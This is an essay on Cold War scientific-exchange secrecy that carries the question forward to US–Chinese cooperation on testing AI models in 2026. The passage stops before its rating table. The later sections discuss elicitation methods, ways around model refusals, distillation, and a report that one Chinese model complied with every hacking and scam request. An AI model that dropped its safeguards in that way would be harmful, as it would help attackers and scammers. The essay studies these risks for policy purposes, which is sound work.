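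There was a good argument for the simpler rule, since by 1984 Corson himself doubted that the grey area was workable. But presidents could move the line between open and classified research, because they decide what agencies may classify. Physics Today noted that Reagan's order of April 1982 had already allowed controls on research results that went beyond those of every president since Truman.

### The exception for existing laws

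Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the policy in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* and gave some of the credit to Richard Perle, the Pentagon official whom many scientists had regarded as an opponent. Branscomb saw that agencies could also restrict research through munitions and export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. The memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed the agencies' legal power over unclassified information and did not mention the value of openness.

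Officials then wrote the new definition into the export regulations. University research would normally count as fundamental, but a project could lose the exemption if the university accepted specific national security controls on it. *Militarily Critical Technologies List* reports that the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research universities, objected that this contradicted the directive. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2004) explains that researchers also lost the exemption if someone reviewed their results for sensitive information before publication.

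A university that agreed to the kind of review the Corson panel had suggested could therefore bring the whole project under export law. Grey-area contracts were still possible, but they became riskier for universities than the panel had intended.

The directive did little for Soviet visitors, because it dealt with research and not with visas, which the State Department could still refuse.

### The return of exchanges

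The two governments signed the new exchange agreement on 21 November 1985, at the end of Reagan's first summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva. It revived the arrangements that had lapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan. The governments had already renewed several specialised agreements on subjects including medicine, agriculture, the oceans and atomic energy. Reagan also wanted large exchanges of high-school and college students, and the governments were discussing a 35-year project on nuclear fusion that would cost at least $3.5 billion.

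In 1985 the National Academy of Sciences separately ended its suspension of joint workshops, which it had imposed in 1980 for six months but kept for five years. Its council made the decision after much debate, while Andrei Sakharov was still in exile. According to the National Research Council, the Academy's council had realised that its contacts with the Soviet Academy were too weak to help persecuted scientists. The change achieved little at first. The Soviet Academy began to answer questions about individuals, but said it would intervene only for its own former employees, who made up less than 10 percent of the names on American lists.

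Specialists from both sides had met privately through the academies since January 1982 to discuss arms control. The American council considered these meetings so important that it had exempted them from its suspension.

Supporters of renewed exchanges could cite more than 25 American evaluations from the 1970s and early 1980s. According to the National Research Council's summary, these found that very little militarily sensitive technology had leaked through exchanges, largely because the two sides had seldom cooperated in militarily important fields. The best projects had specific aims and brought together scientists of roughly equal ability. However, some of the evaluators belonged to organisations that ran exchanges. Their explanation for why so little had leaked also would not apply if new programmes moved into more sensitive fields.

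In 1985 the White House science office rated Soviet scientists as comparable to Americans in mathematics, materials science, fluid dynamics and laser physics, but weaker in computer science and molecular biology. Americans therefore had much to learn from them in some of the fields that mattered most to weapons designers.

### The Heritage Foundation's case against the exchanges

The Heritage Foundation published the main conservative criticism in January 1986. Its website lists the paper under Phillips, but the paper ends with the signature of Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist in Soviet studies. The paper accepted that American experts on Soviet affairs gained from living in the Soviet Union, but argued that scientific exchanges mostly helped the Soviet military and that the Geneva agreement would encourage officials to approve them too quickly.

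According to the paper, Soviet planners could send scientists in their thirties and forties from universities and Academy institutes, with no visible military background, instead of weapons designers, whom Washington would probably refuse. The planners could then pass on whatever these visitors learned. Like the CIA, the paper warned that what visitors saw in American laboratories could help Soviet intelligence plan thefts.

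The American side could expect less in return. Under a 1983 Soviet law, scientists faced up to eight years of hard labour for giving foreigners professional information without permission. Those who travelled had instructions to discuss only what had already appeared in Soviet publications. Careful Soviet scientists would therefore listen a great deal but disclose little, even if the exchange agreement promised more.

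Phillips also gave two examples. Talis Bachman, an Estonian psychologist, studied how people interact with machines at Vanderbilt University in 1980–81 and attended a demonstration of Pentagon-funded work in the field. The field was relevant to cockpit displays that project flight data onto the glass in front of a pilot. Gennady Vasil'ev came in 1984 to study oil and gas pipelines, although the United States had recently quarrelled with its allies over selling pipeline equipment to the Soviet Union.

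The paper then counted the visitors whom ten Soviet institutes with military ties had sent through IREX in the previous decade, a total of 36. IREX and its predecessor brought 1,770 Soviets to the United States between 1958 and 1983, or about 70 a year. At that rate, the 36 would be about 5 percent of a decade's visitors. The list may have been incomplete, and an institute's reputation is weak evidence of what one visitor did. Still, the count is better evidence for screening certain applicants more closely than for a general claim that the exchanges served the military.

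The paper also counted sonar data and designs for precision measuring machines as gains from scientific exchanges, although the Soviet organisations that obtained them had many other ways to collect such information.

Its criticism of American management was stronger. In the late 1970s, nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year came under agreements run by departments such as Energy and Agriculture. These departments did not always require full details about visitors in advance, and they pressed the State Department to issue visas. IREX did get these details early, and it had recently persuaded the Soviets to admit more Americans who studied current Soviet affairs.

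The Heritage paper proposed several reforms:

- A bipartisan committee would evaluate all exchanges that received federal money and report publicly to Congress every year.
- No new scientific programme would begin without a "sound risk assessment", and émigré Soviet scientists would help to prepare it.
- COMEX, the intelligence agencies' committee on exchanges, could overrule departments that ran exchanges, and the Defense Department would review every programme and participant.
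- The number of Soviet scientists admitted would depend on how many American specialists could study contemporary Soviet politics without obstruction.

A risk assessment before each programme would have filled a gap, since officials during détente had often approved projects for diplomatic reasons. A public annual report would have given outsiders figures they had never had. But the paper gave no method for estimating a programme's risk, and it recommended studying the benefits only of past exchanges. An assessor who counted only possible losses would have found a reason to reject almost any programme with a good laboratory. The proposed quota would not have made visits safer, because a historian's access to a Moscow archive does not reduce what a metallurgist learns at MIT.

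### What export controls cost and saved

The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, published in 1987, came closer to comparing costs and benefits, though for trade rather than exchanges. Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, chaired the panel. Its members included the former defense secretary Melvin Laird and Admiral Inman, who in 1982 had helped raise the alarm about Soviet collection.

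The panel accepted that the Soviet effort was large and often successful. It listed espionage, illegal diversion and legal sales, but not scientific exchange, as the three main channels for militarily significant technology. Export controls could do nothing about espionage, which accounted for a high proportion of Soviet successes. But they slowed Soviet buyers and raised the prices they paid, mostly in a narrow range of goods such as chip-making equipment and very fast computers.

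The controls burdened a much wider range of trade. The panel's consultants examined 1,618 licence applications and found that only about 13 percent concerned very sensitive items. About two-thirds concerned goods of so little military importance that an exporter could have shipped them to China without CoCom's prior approval. Ninety percent of individual applications were for exports to non-communist countries.

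The panel also surveyed 170 companies. In the year before May 1986, 52 percent had lost sales mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer to buy from other countries. These firms had an interest in reporting harm, but the government had opened its licence files to the panel, and the files independently showed how broad the controls were.

The panel's consultant William Finan estimated that controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, which described a draft of the study, added that this meant 188,000 lost jobs and that the total reached $17.1 billion when the effects on other businesses were included. The Congressional Research Service (2000) later warned that people often mistake lost export sales for the economic cost of controls, which is usually only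 a fraction of those sales, and gave estimates ranging from $500 million to $14 billion a year.

The Pentagon estimated that without the controls the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. At both ends of this range, the Pentagon assumed that the United States would need about $15 to offset each dollar the Soviets saved. The panel questioned the estimates, and the Pentagon declined to supply the data behind them.

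If both sets of numbers were right, the controls as a whole roughly paid for themselves, because $9.3 billion is within the Pentagon's range. But the panel's evidence suggested that most of the benefit came from a small part of the list and most of the cost from the rest, so a shorter list could have kept much of the protection at a lower cost. The panel recommended narrowing the controls and coordinating them with allies. It also wanted the government to restrict foreign researchers sparingly, because they contributed so much to American innovation.

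Perle dismissed the study as the opinion of "largely interested parties", because the panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. His objection was less convincing because the panel also included former defense and intelligence officials. The panel thought most Soviet dual-use technology was still five to ten years behind the West's and that the gap was not closing. This could mean that the controls were working or that the Soviet Union could not make good use of what it obtained, and the panel could not fully separate the two explanations.

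### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Two projects of the later 1980s had a narrower purpose than the older exchanges. Scientists from each country went to the other to take measurements that both governments needed for arms control.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. Such stations can detect underground explosions by recording ground movement. The Soviet government had suspended nuclear testing in August 1985 and wanted a complete ban. The Reagan administration opposed a ban, partly because it doubted that the United States could detect small Soviet tests.

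American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan in July 1986 and later added two more stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. Both sides received the recordings, and the scientists published their analyses. They found that the area had little background noise and that its hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which made small explosions easier to detect. In September 1987 they tested this with chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons.

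Soviet officials protected their weapons programme by having the American seismologists' instruments switched off during nuclear tests, which resumed in February 1987. The seismologists could still use the stations to study how seismic waves travelled through the ground, but not to study the bombs.

This limit removed the most valuable military data, but the project could still do most of its scientific work. Supporters of a test ban used the results in Washington to argue that monitoring was practical. The project also showed that Moscow would let Americans operate instruments near one of its most secret sites. However, this was a private agreement that the Soviet side could suspend during tests, so it was far weaker than a treaty right to monitor them.

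### The Joint Verification Experiment

The governments' own project concerned a 1974 treaty, signed but not yet ratified, that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Seismologists could estimate an explosion's size from far away, but their estimates depended on the local rock, and experts disagreed about how much to adjust for it. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement, while the Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, a method that required access to the test site.

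For CORRTEX, engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the one containing the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable, and a recorder sends electrical pulses along it to measure how much is left. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so engineers can work out the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens.

The two governments tried both approaches in 1988. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August with Soviet specialists present, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September with Americans present. Each visiting team measured the host's explosion with its own equipment. Seismic stations in both countries also recorded the tests, and each government gave the other data on five earlier explosions so that seismologists could calibrate their estimates.

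The hosts did not reveal how their bombs worked. Keeping visitors away from the bomb was not enough, because a cable so close to it could pick up electrical signals that gave away details of its design. The verification rules that the governments signed in June 1990 let the host use devices that blocked such signals. Visitors also had to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose which set they would use and could examine the other.

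The experiment helped the governments agree on those rules, which provided for both methods, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Critics of CORRTEX had argued that seismic monitoring was already good enough and that a cable beside a declared test could not detect a secret one. The experiment made it easier to verify the size of an announced explosion, but the second objection still held, since finding secret tests continued to depend on seismology and intelligence.

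These projects also gave visitors less know-how than a long stay in a university laboratory. The visitors had to learn enough to trust a measurement, and the hosts could plan in advance what to show them. The work still required close contact with a secret programme, so the hosts had to decide which signals each instrument could record and when.

### The directive since the Cold War

NSDD-189 outlasted the Soviet Union, but officials had to keep reaffirming it. In November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that it remained in force. The following March, as Shea reports, the Defense Department drafted a regulation that would have extended its controls to basic and applied research. In June 2008 a Pentagon under secretary, John Young, told the armed services and defense agencies to leave unclassified fundamental research unrestricted.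 The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes his order as a response to complaints about restrictions that had grown since 2001. His successor, Ashton Carter, repeated it in almost the same words in 2010. Two orders in two years suggest that contract officers were still adding restrictions.

Concern about China then put the rule under more pressure. In 2019 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, studied the problem for the National Science Foundation. It concluded that some foreign governments were exploiting American research, but that universities and agencies could handle much of this as a research integrity problem, for example by requiring scientists to disclose foreign funding. It advised the government to keep NSDD-189 and avoid new categories of controlled but unclassified research.

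Policy mostly followed this approach. In January 2021 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-33, that strengthened disclosure rules for people who receive federal research money. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that NSDD-189's framework had "largely persisted" and that newer policies concentrated on researchers' relationships and conduct instead of controlling information. JASON also upheld the directive's principles in 2024, but noted that academic research had moved closer to commercial use and that civilian technology mattered more to armed forces than it had in 1985.

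Congressional critics thought this policy left too much research open. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, identified about 1,400 papers published in two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 of them involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry. The committee objected that the Pentagon allowed such partnerships, even with companies on its own list of security threats, as long as the research was fundamental.

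A joint paper shows that people worked together, but not what else they passed on. The committee's more striking evidence was a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which credited a 12-year partnership with an American professor with helping China develop materials and technologies for advanced weapons. Like the Soviet ministries' reports of savings, the document may exaggerate, since officials who support a partnership have reason to praise it. But it links a specific academic partnership to military work more directly than anything the Corson panel reported.

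Congress and the Pentagon have since restricted who may take part. The AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that the defense acts for 2025 and 2026 limit Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with listed foreign institutions. In a December 2025 memorandum, the Pentagon barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) includes the same prohibition and automated vetting of proposals among its measures for protecting research.

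Restrictions that Congress writes into law fit the directive's exception for statutes, and these restrictions leave researchers free to publish. But they limit how scientists carry out unclassified research by restricting whom they can work with. In August 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their financial and research ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal money.

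## US–Chinese contacts on AI evaluation and how they differ from the Soviet case

In 2026, while Congress and the Pentagon were restricting university research with China, the American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. One proposed subject was AI evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities, dangerous uses and safeguards. By late November the governments had announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but no programme for their evaluators to work together.

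### Official talks

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks achieved little, and accounts differ on why. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 study of the agencies involved, attributes the limited results to both sides' lack of technical expertise. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump.

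Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, told CNBC that it would cover ways to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported that month. According to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the two sides discussed AI alongside trade in September. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue for November. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits.

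On 10 November, Bessent went further and said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

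Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He mentioned no agreement on testing in the remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in mid-December.

### The evaluators and their contacts

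The main American government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements, but CAISI cannot block a release. It can test many Chinese models without their makers' help, because Chinese companies often publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model.

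CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. In 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in late 2025 by another Chinese company, Moonshot. CAISI found that the model was weaker than leading American models at hacking and software tasks, and that it was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart assessed the hacking abilities of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3, within days of its release (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

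These tests of Chinese models were not joint work with Chinese evaluators. In a statement published by NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the 2025 report as a comparison of American and "adversary AI". Such language makes it awkward for Chinese scientists to work with CAISI. CAISI's freedom to publish was also uncertain. Administration officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its public reports, although the joint assessment with Britain appeared the next month.

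China has no single equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some of its members test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the association itself does not. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US government's Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions, which would complicate any formal partnership.

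The United States works much more closely with its allies than with China. It shares evaluation methods with nine other governments, including Britain's, through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reported that the network began without China. In July 2026 the Asia Society concluded that American officials, including those from CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

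Most of the contact is therefore unofficial. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have run a dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, has counted 12 unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, as the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel reported in September 2026. On 18 July, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening discussion in Shanghai on evaluation and standards, described in Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Such meetings let specialists compare approaches but offer far less practical training than the long laboratory visits of the Soviet exchanges.

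### What evaluators could share

Suppose an American evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer networks. The test produces five kinds of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Invented example | Main risk of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | The model broke into 12 of 40 practice networks | Rivals learn where the model is strong or weak |
| Test questions | The 40 practice networks | Developers train on them, so later scores mean little |
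| Scoring methods | What counts as a break-in, and how many attempts the model gets | Usually small, unless the rules reveal what a government fears most |
| Elicitation methods | Instructions and tools that raise the score from 12 to 25 | The same methods make the model more useful for real attacks |
| Knowledge of safeguards | Requests the model refuses, and tricks that get around the refusals | Attackers can use the tricks until the company fixes the weakness |

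Two evaluators can get very different results from the same model if they score it differently. If a model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, an evaluator who allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 10 percent, while one who allows ten will record about 65 percent. American and Chinese evaluators would need to know each other's scoring rules to compare results.

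Most scoring rules reveal little about how to build a model, but governments may still keep some of them secret. A June 2026 US executive order set up a classified test to determine which models have advanced hacking abilities. According to the Asia Society, officials worried that publishing the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations.

Elicitation covers the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability in a test. A model may fail a task at first, then succeed with better tools, more time or different instructions. Evaluators learn what works largely by trial and error, and a published score may reveal little of that work. Elicitation is therefore the closest of the five kinds to know-how. A partner who learned these methods could use them to test its own models more thoroughly and for other purposes.

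A general description of a weakness in a model's safeguards may help another company protect its own model, while the exact words that exploit it would help an attacker immediately. Evaluators can sometimes share only the description. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The agency and Anthropic also developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. They are sharing the method behind it with other developers through an industry group, but sharing it with a Chinese institute would be a much bigger step.

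### The case for contact

Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in May 2026 that a dangerous model can cause harm anywhere, whichever country built it. He also thought that existing tests were immature and that Americans and Chinese could improve them faster by comparing methods. He suggested starting with how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems.

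He would not let evaluators explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that could increase the danger. He wanted American officials to consult AI companies about what was safe to discuss, and he opposed relaxing chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. Researchers at Brookings made a similar proposal in July that also ruled out Chinese access to American models.

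Chinese evaluators may have something to offer in return. Singer reported that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered its results similar to his company's. If he is right, Americans could check some of their findings against independent work. They would also give away less, because the Chinese evaluators would already know some of what the Americans could teach them.

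*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials also expected talks to reveal China's technical advances and vulnerabilities. American officials had made a similar argument for the Soviet exchanges. In September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration to support dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). They said the two countries had no reliable way to warn each other about AI dangers or deal with them together.

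Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University pointed to Cold War cooperation on technology for verifying arms control, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. He argued that the United States and China could likewise share ways of testing whether AI models would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The comparison is useful because arms control specialists had to share methods of measurement without revealing weapon designs. But AI evaluators may find it harder to share their methods without revealing something dangerous, because attackers can use the same methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

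Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, and the risk that AI would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was among the topics with the best combined ratings. But the former officials gave only two topics a better-than-even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the results suggest that people who have negotiated with China expect less from talks, even when they value the goal.

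### The counterintelligence case

Opponents of closer contact think China is already taking American AI technology and would use meetings to get more. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. In June David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified at a House hearing where witnesses described decades of Chinese technology theft. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that other witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures.

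Much of the recent concern is about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models.

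These concerns apply particularly to evaluators. Someone who knows how to get a model's best work could help a rival choose better questions for distillation. Evaluators may also know which safeguards have failed and which abilities a company has not yet announced. A Chinese visitor could learn some of this in conversation without taking a document. As the CIA had warned about Soviet visitors, even a hint about which method worked could guide collection by other means.

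The Just Security article, by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposes instead that the United States test Chinese models with its allies, publish the results, and use export controls and sanctions to slow Chinese developers. This would produce much of the public evidence that supporters of contact want, and Chinese evaluators would learn nothing new beyond what the allies published. But it would not let Americans ask Chinese evaluators about models that Chinese companies had not released.

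Other critics accept limited talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published in May, expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and favoured a narrow dialogue backed by strong pressure on export controls. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from the same month, supported talks but opposed formal agreements because neither side could verify them. It cited the huge biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union secretly built after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. The institute also wanted engineers rather than diplomats to attend. Engineers would make technical talks more useful, but those best able to discuss evaluation could also reveal the most.

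The critics' evidence mainly concerns channels other than evaluation exchanges. A company can distil a model by sending it many questions through ordinary accounts, or it can smuggle chips, and neither requires contact with evaluators. These cases show that Chinese developers have a strong interest in American technology, but they do not show how much an evaluation exchange would add to the losses. There has been too little contact to measure that, whereas the Corson panel could examine more than 20 years of Soviet visits.

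### A lead measured in months

In 1985 the Pentagon thought the West was four to six years ahead of the Soviet Union in microelectronics. The American lead in AI is much shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best Chinese model with published weights about three months behind the best public models with private weights. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a longer gap in hacking ability. That spring, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

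These estimates used different models and tests, so they do not show how quickly the gap is changing. They also leave out unreleased models, so the actual American lead could be longer.

The short lead strengthens the case for sharing evaluation methods that Chinese specialists would soon work out themselves, since withholding them gains little time. But it weakens the case for sharing anything that would speed up model development, because knowledge that saved a rival two months would remove two-thirds of a three-month lead, compared with about 3 percent of a five-year lead.

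Sharing something by mistake could also do harm much sooner. Western technology usually took years to appear in a Soviet weapon, but a developer might use a new elicitation method the same day. This weakens the case for unplanned technical conversations and strengthens the case for exchanges in which evaluators share older material. Withholding material for six months would have protected little of a five-year lead in microelectronics, but six months could be longer than the current lead in AI.

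### Public models and private know-how

American scientists often had to visit Soviet institutes to judge how good Soviet science was. American evaluators have less need to visit China because many of the best Chinese models have published weights, so they can run them on their own computers. This weakens the case for exchange as a source of intelligence. But evaluators cannot learn from the weights how a company tested its model or what it plans to release next. According to the Just Security article, Chinese developers neither test their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. Meetings could provide some of the missing information if Chinese evaluators were free to answer questions.

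Chinese researchers have less access to American models than Americans have to Chinese ones, because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model they cannot use, but the Asia Society warned that people in Washington could easily interpret requests for access as an attempt to obtain American technology. An exchange that depended on access to American models would therefore be much harder to defend than one about methods both sides had already published.

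Another difference is that private companies hold the most valuable know-how, whereas Soviet scholars mostly visited universities. AI companies know how they trained their models, how to get the best work out of them and where their safeguards fail. Government evaluators learn some of this through voluntary agreements. If a company thought its secrets might reach Chinese rivals, it could stop cooperating with CAISI, and the United States would lose some of its ability to test American models. This risk weakens the case for exchanges that involve evaluators who know company secrets.

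Some outside evaluators have recently begun working more closely with AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR and three other organisations. An independent evaluator who once worked mainly with public models may now know about unreleased ones, which weakens the case for sending such people to open-ended technical meetings with Chinese colleagues.

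The agreements also provide a partial safeguard by letting Anthropic require narrow redactions in METR's reports and letting OpenAI remove confidential information and request delays in publication. Evaluators could bring the reviewed reports to a meeting with Chinese specialists, which strengthens the case for exchanging written findings. But redaction does not limit what a report's author might say when a colleague asks how the test worked.

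The Asia Society saw no sign that Chinese companies had brought government evaluators into their laboratories to the same extent as American companies had. If they had not, a visitor from China might have less company know-how to share than an American host. As the Soviet programmes had shown, exchanging the same number of visitors would not ensure that both sides benefited equally.

### Military use and shared danger

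Soviet secrecy kept many researchers apart from weapons designers, but China has tried to bring the two closer. Since 2018 its armed forces have had local groups that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users, according to the Asia Society. The existence of these groups weakens the case for sharing know-how on the assumption that it will stay in civilian laboratories, though it does not show how well the groups work.

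The difference that most favours exchange is that Americans could benefit directly from better Chinese testing. Americans gained no protection when a Soviet institute learned to make better metal. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models with published weights are already widely used across the American economy. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, a weakness that could hurt people in either country. Comparable American models refused nearly all of the requests.

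Knowledge of safeguards would give only limited protection, because someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A Chinese company also cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Better testing would help most if evaluators found the danger before the company released the model and the company was willing to delay the release.

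## Applying the Bucy and Corson tests to an AI evaluation exchange

Suppose the American and Chinese governments agree to hold four three-day meetings in a year on testing AI models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking. CAISI leads the American group, and a Chinese laboratory that tests models leads the other. The governments want evaluators in both countries to get better at noticing dangerous models before developers release them. This hypothetical programme resembles what Bessent said he expected from the official talks in November 2026.

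The two groups propose five items:

- test results that each side has already published
- a joint test of a model whose weights anyone can download
- test questions that neither side has published
- detailed elicitation methods, which a Chinese evaluator would learn during a nine-month placement in an American laboratory
- knowledge of how the safeguards on current models fail

Bucy's task force designed its questions for factories and machine tools, and Corson's panel designed its criteria for university research, so applying either to AI evaluation takes some judgement. Neither test accounts for governments wanting the other side to learn, as they do in this example.

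### What researchers think rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared the risks of cooperating in four technical areas. For each area, they asked whether joint work might advance the most capable AI systems, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do damage. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks could require detailed knowledge of those networks. A dishonest partner could also hide a weakness in software that both sides use.

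Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could most easily cooperate on verification and protocols. Verification means checking a claim that someone has made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are agreed procedures, for instance for reporting accidents, and writing them mostly requires knowledge that both sides already have. The researchers considered shared infrastructure and evaluation more difficult, but did not advise against either.

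They saw limited risk in writing benchmarks together or in testing models for false and biased content. They worried more about tests of hacking ability, which could expose sensitive information, and elicitation methods, which could directly improve a rival's models. Evaluators found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now include this instruction in their models' system prompts. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it.

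Singer, whose 2026 proposal also favoured sharing some testing methods, was one of the paper's 22 authors, so the two proposals are not independent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) was more cautious, and suggested that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management procedures and incident reporting. Following that advice would remove most of the invented agenda.

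*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns organisers of unofficial dialogues against spreading information on how to build AI with greater offensive or dual-use abilities, and against accidentally revealing what existing systems can do. The Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* drew on more than 40 American and Chinese documents to find common ground, leaving out subjects that were too sensitive. This is a good way to find topics that both governments will discuss, but agreement on a topic does not show that specialists can share the technical details safely.

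The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors came from Chinese companies and from Chinese and Western research institutions, called for coordinated evaluations whose results other countries could compare and review. It also called for more countries to have access to evaluation tools and standard methods. But it did not examine military uses of AI, so it offers little help with the question that troubled Bucy and Corson.

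None of these proposals applied the Cold War tests.

### Rating the five items

The table rates each item by Bucy's two main concerns, active teaching and lead time, and by the four grey-area criteria that Corson's National Academies panel set. The panel's criteria are, in short, (1) a fast-moving field, (2) a direct military use or a dual-use production process, (3) a significant near-term military gain, in this case for China, and (4) no other source with weaker controls.

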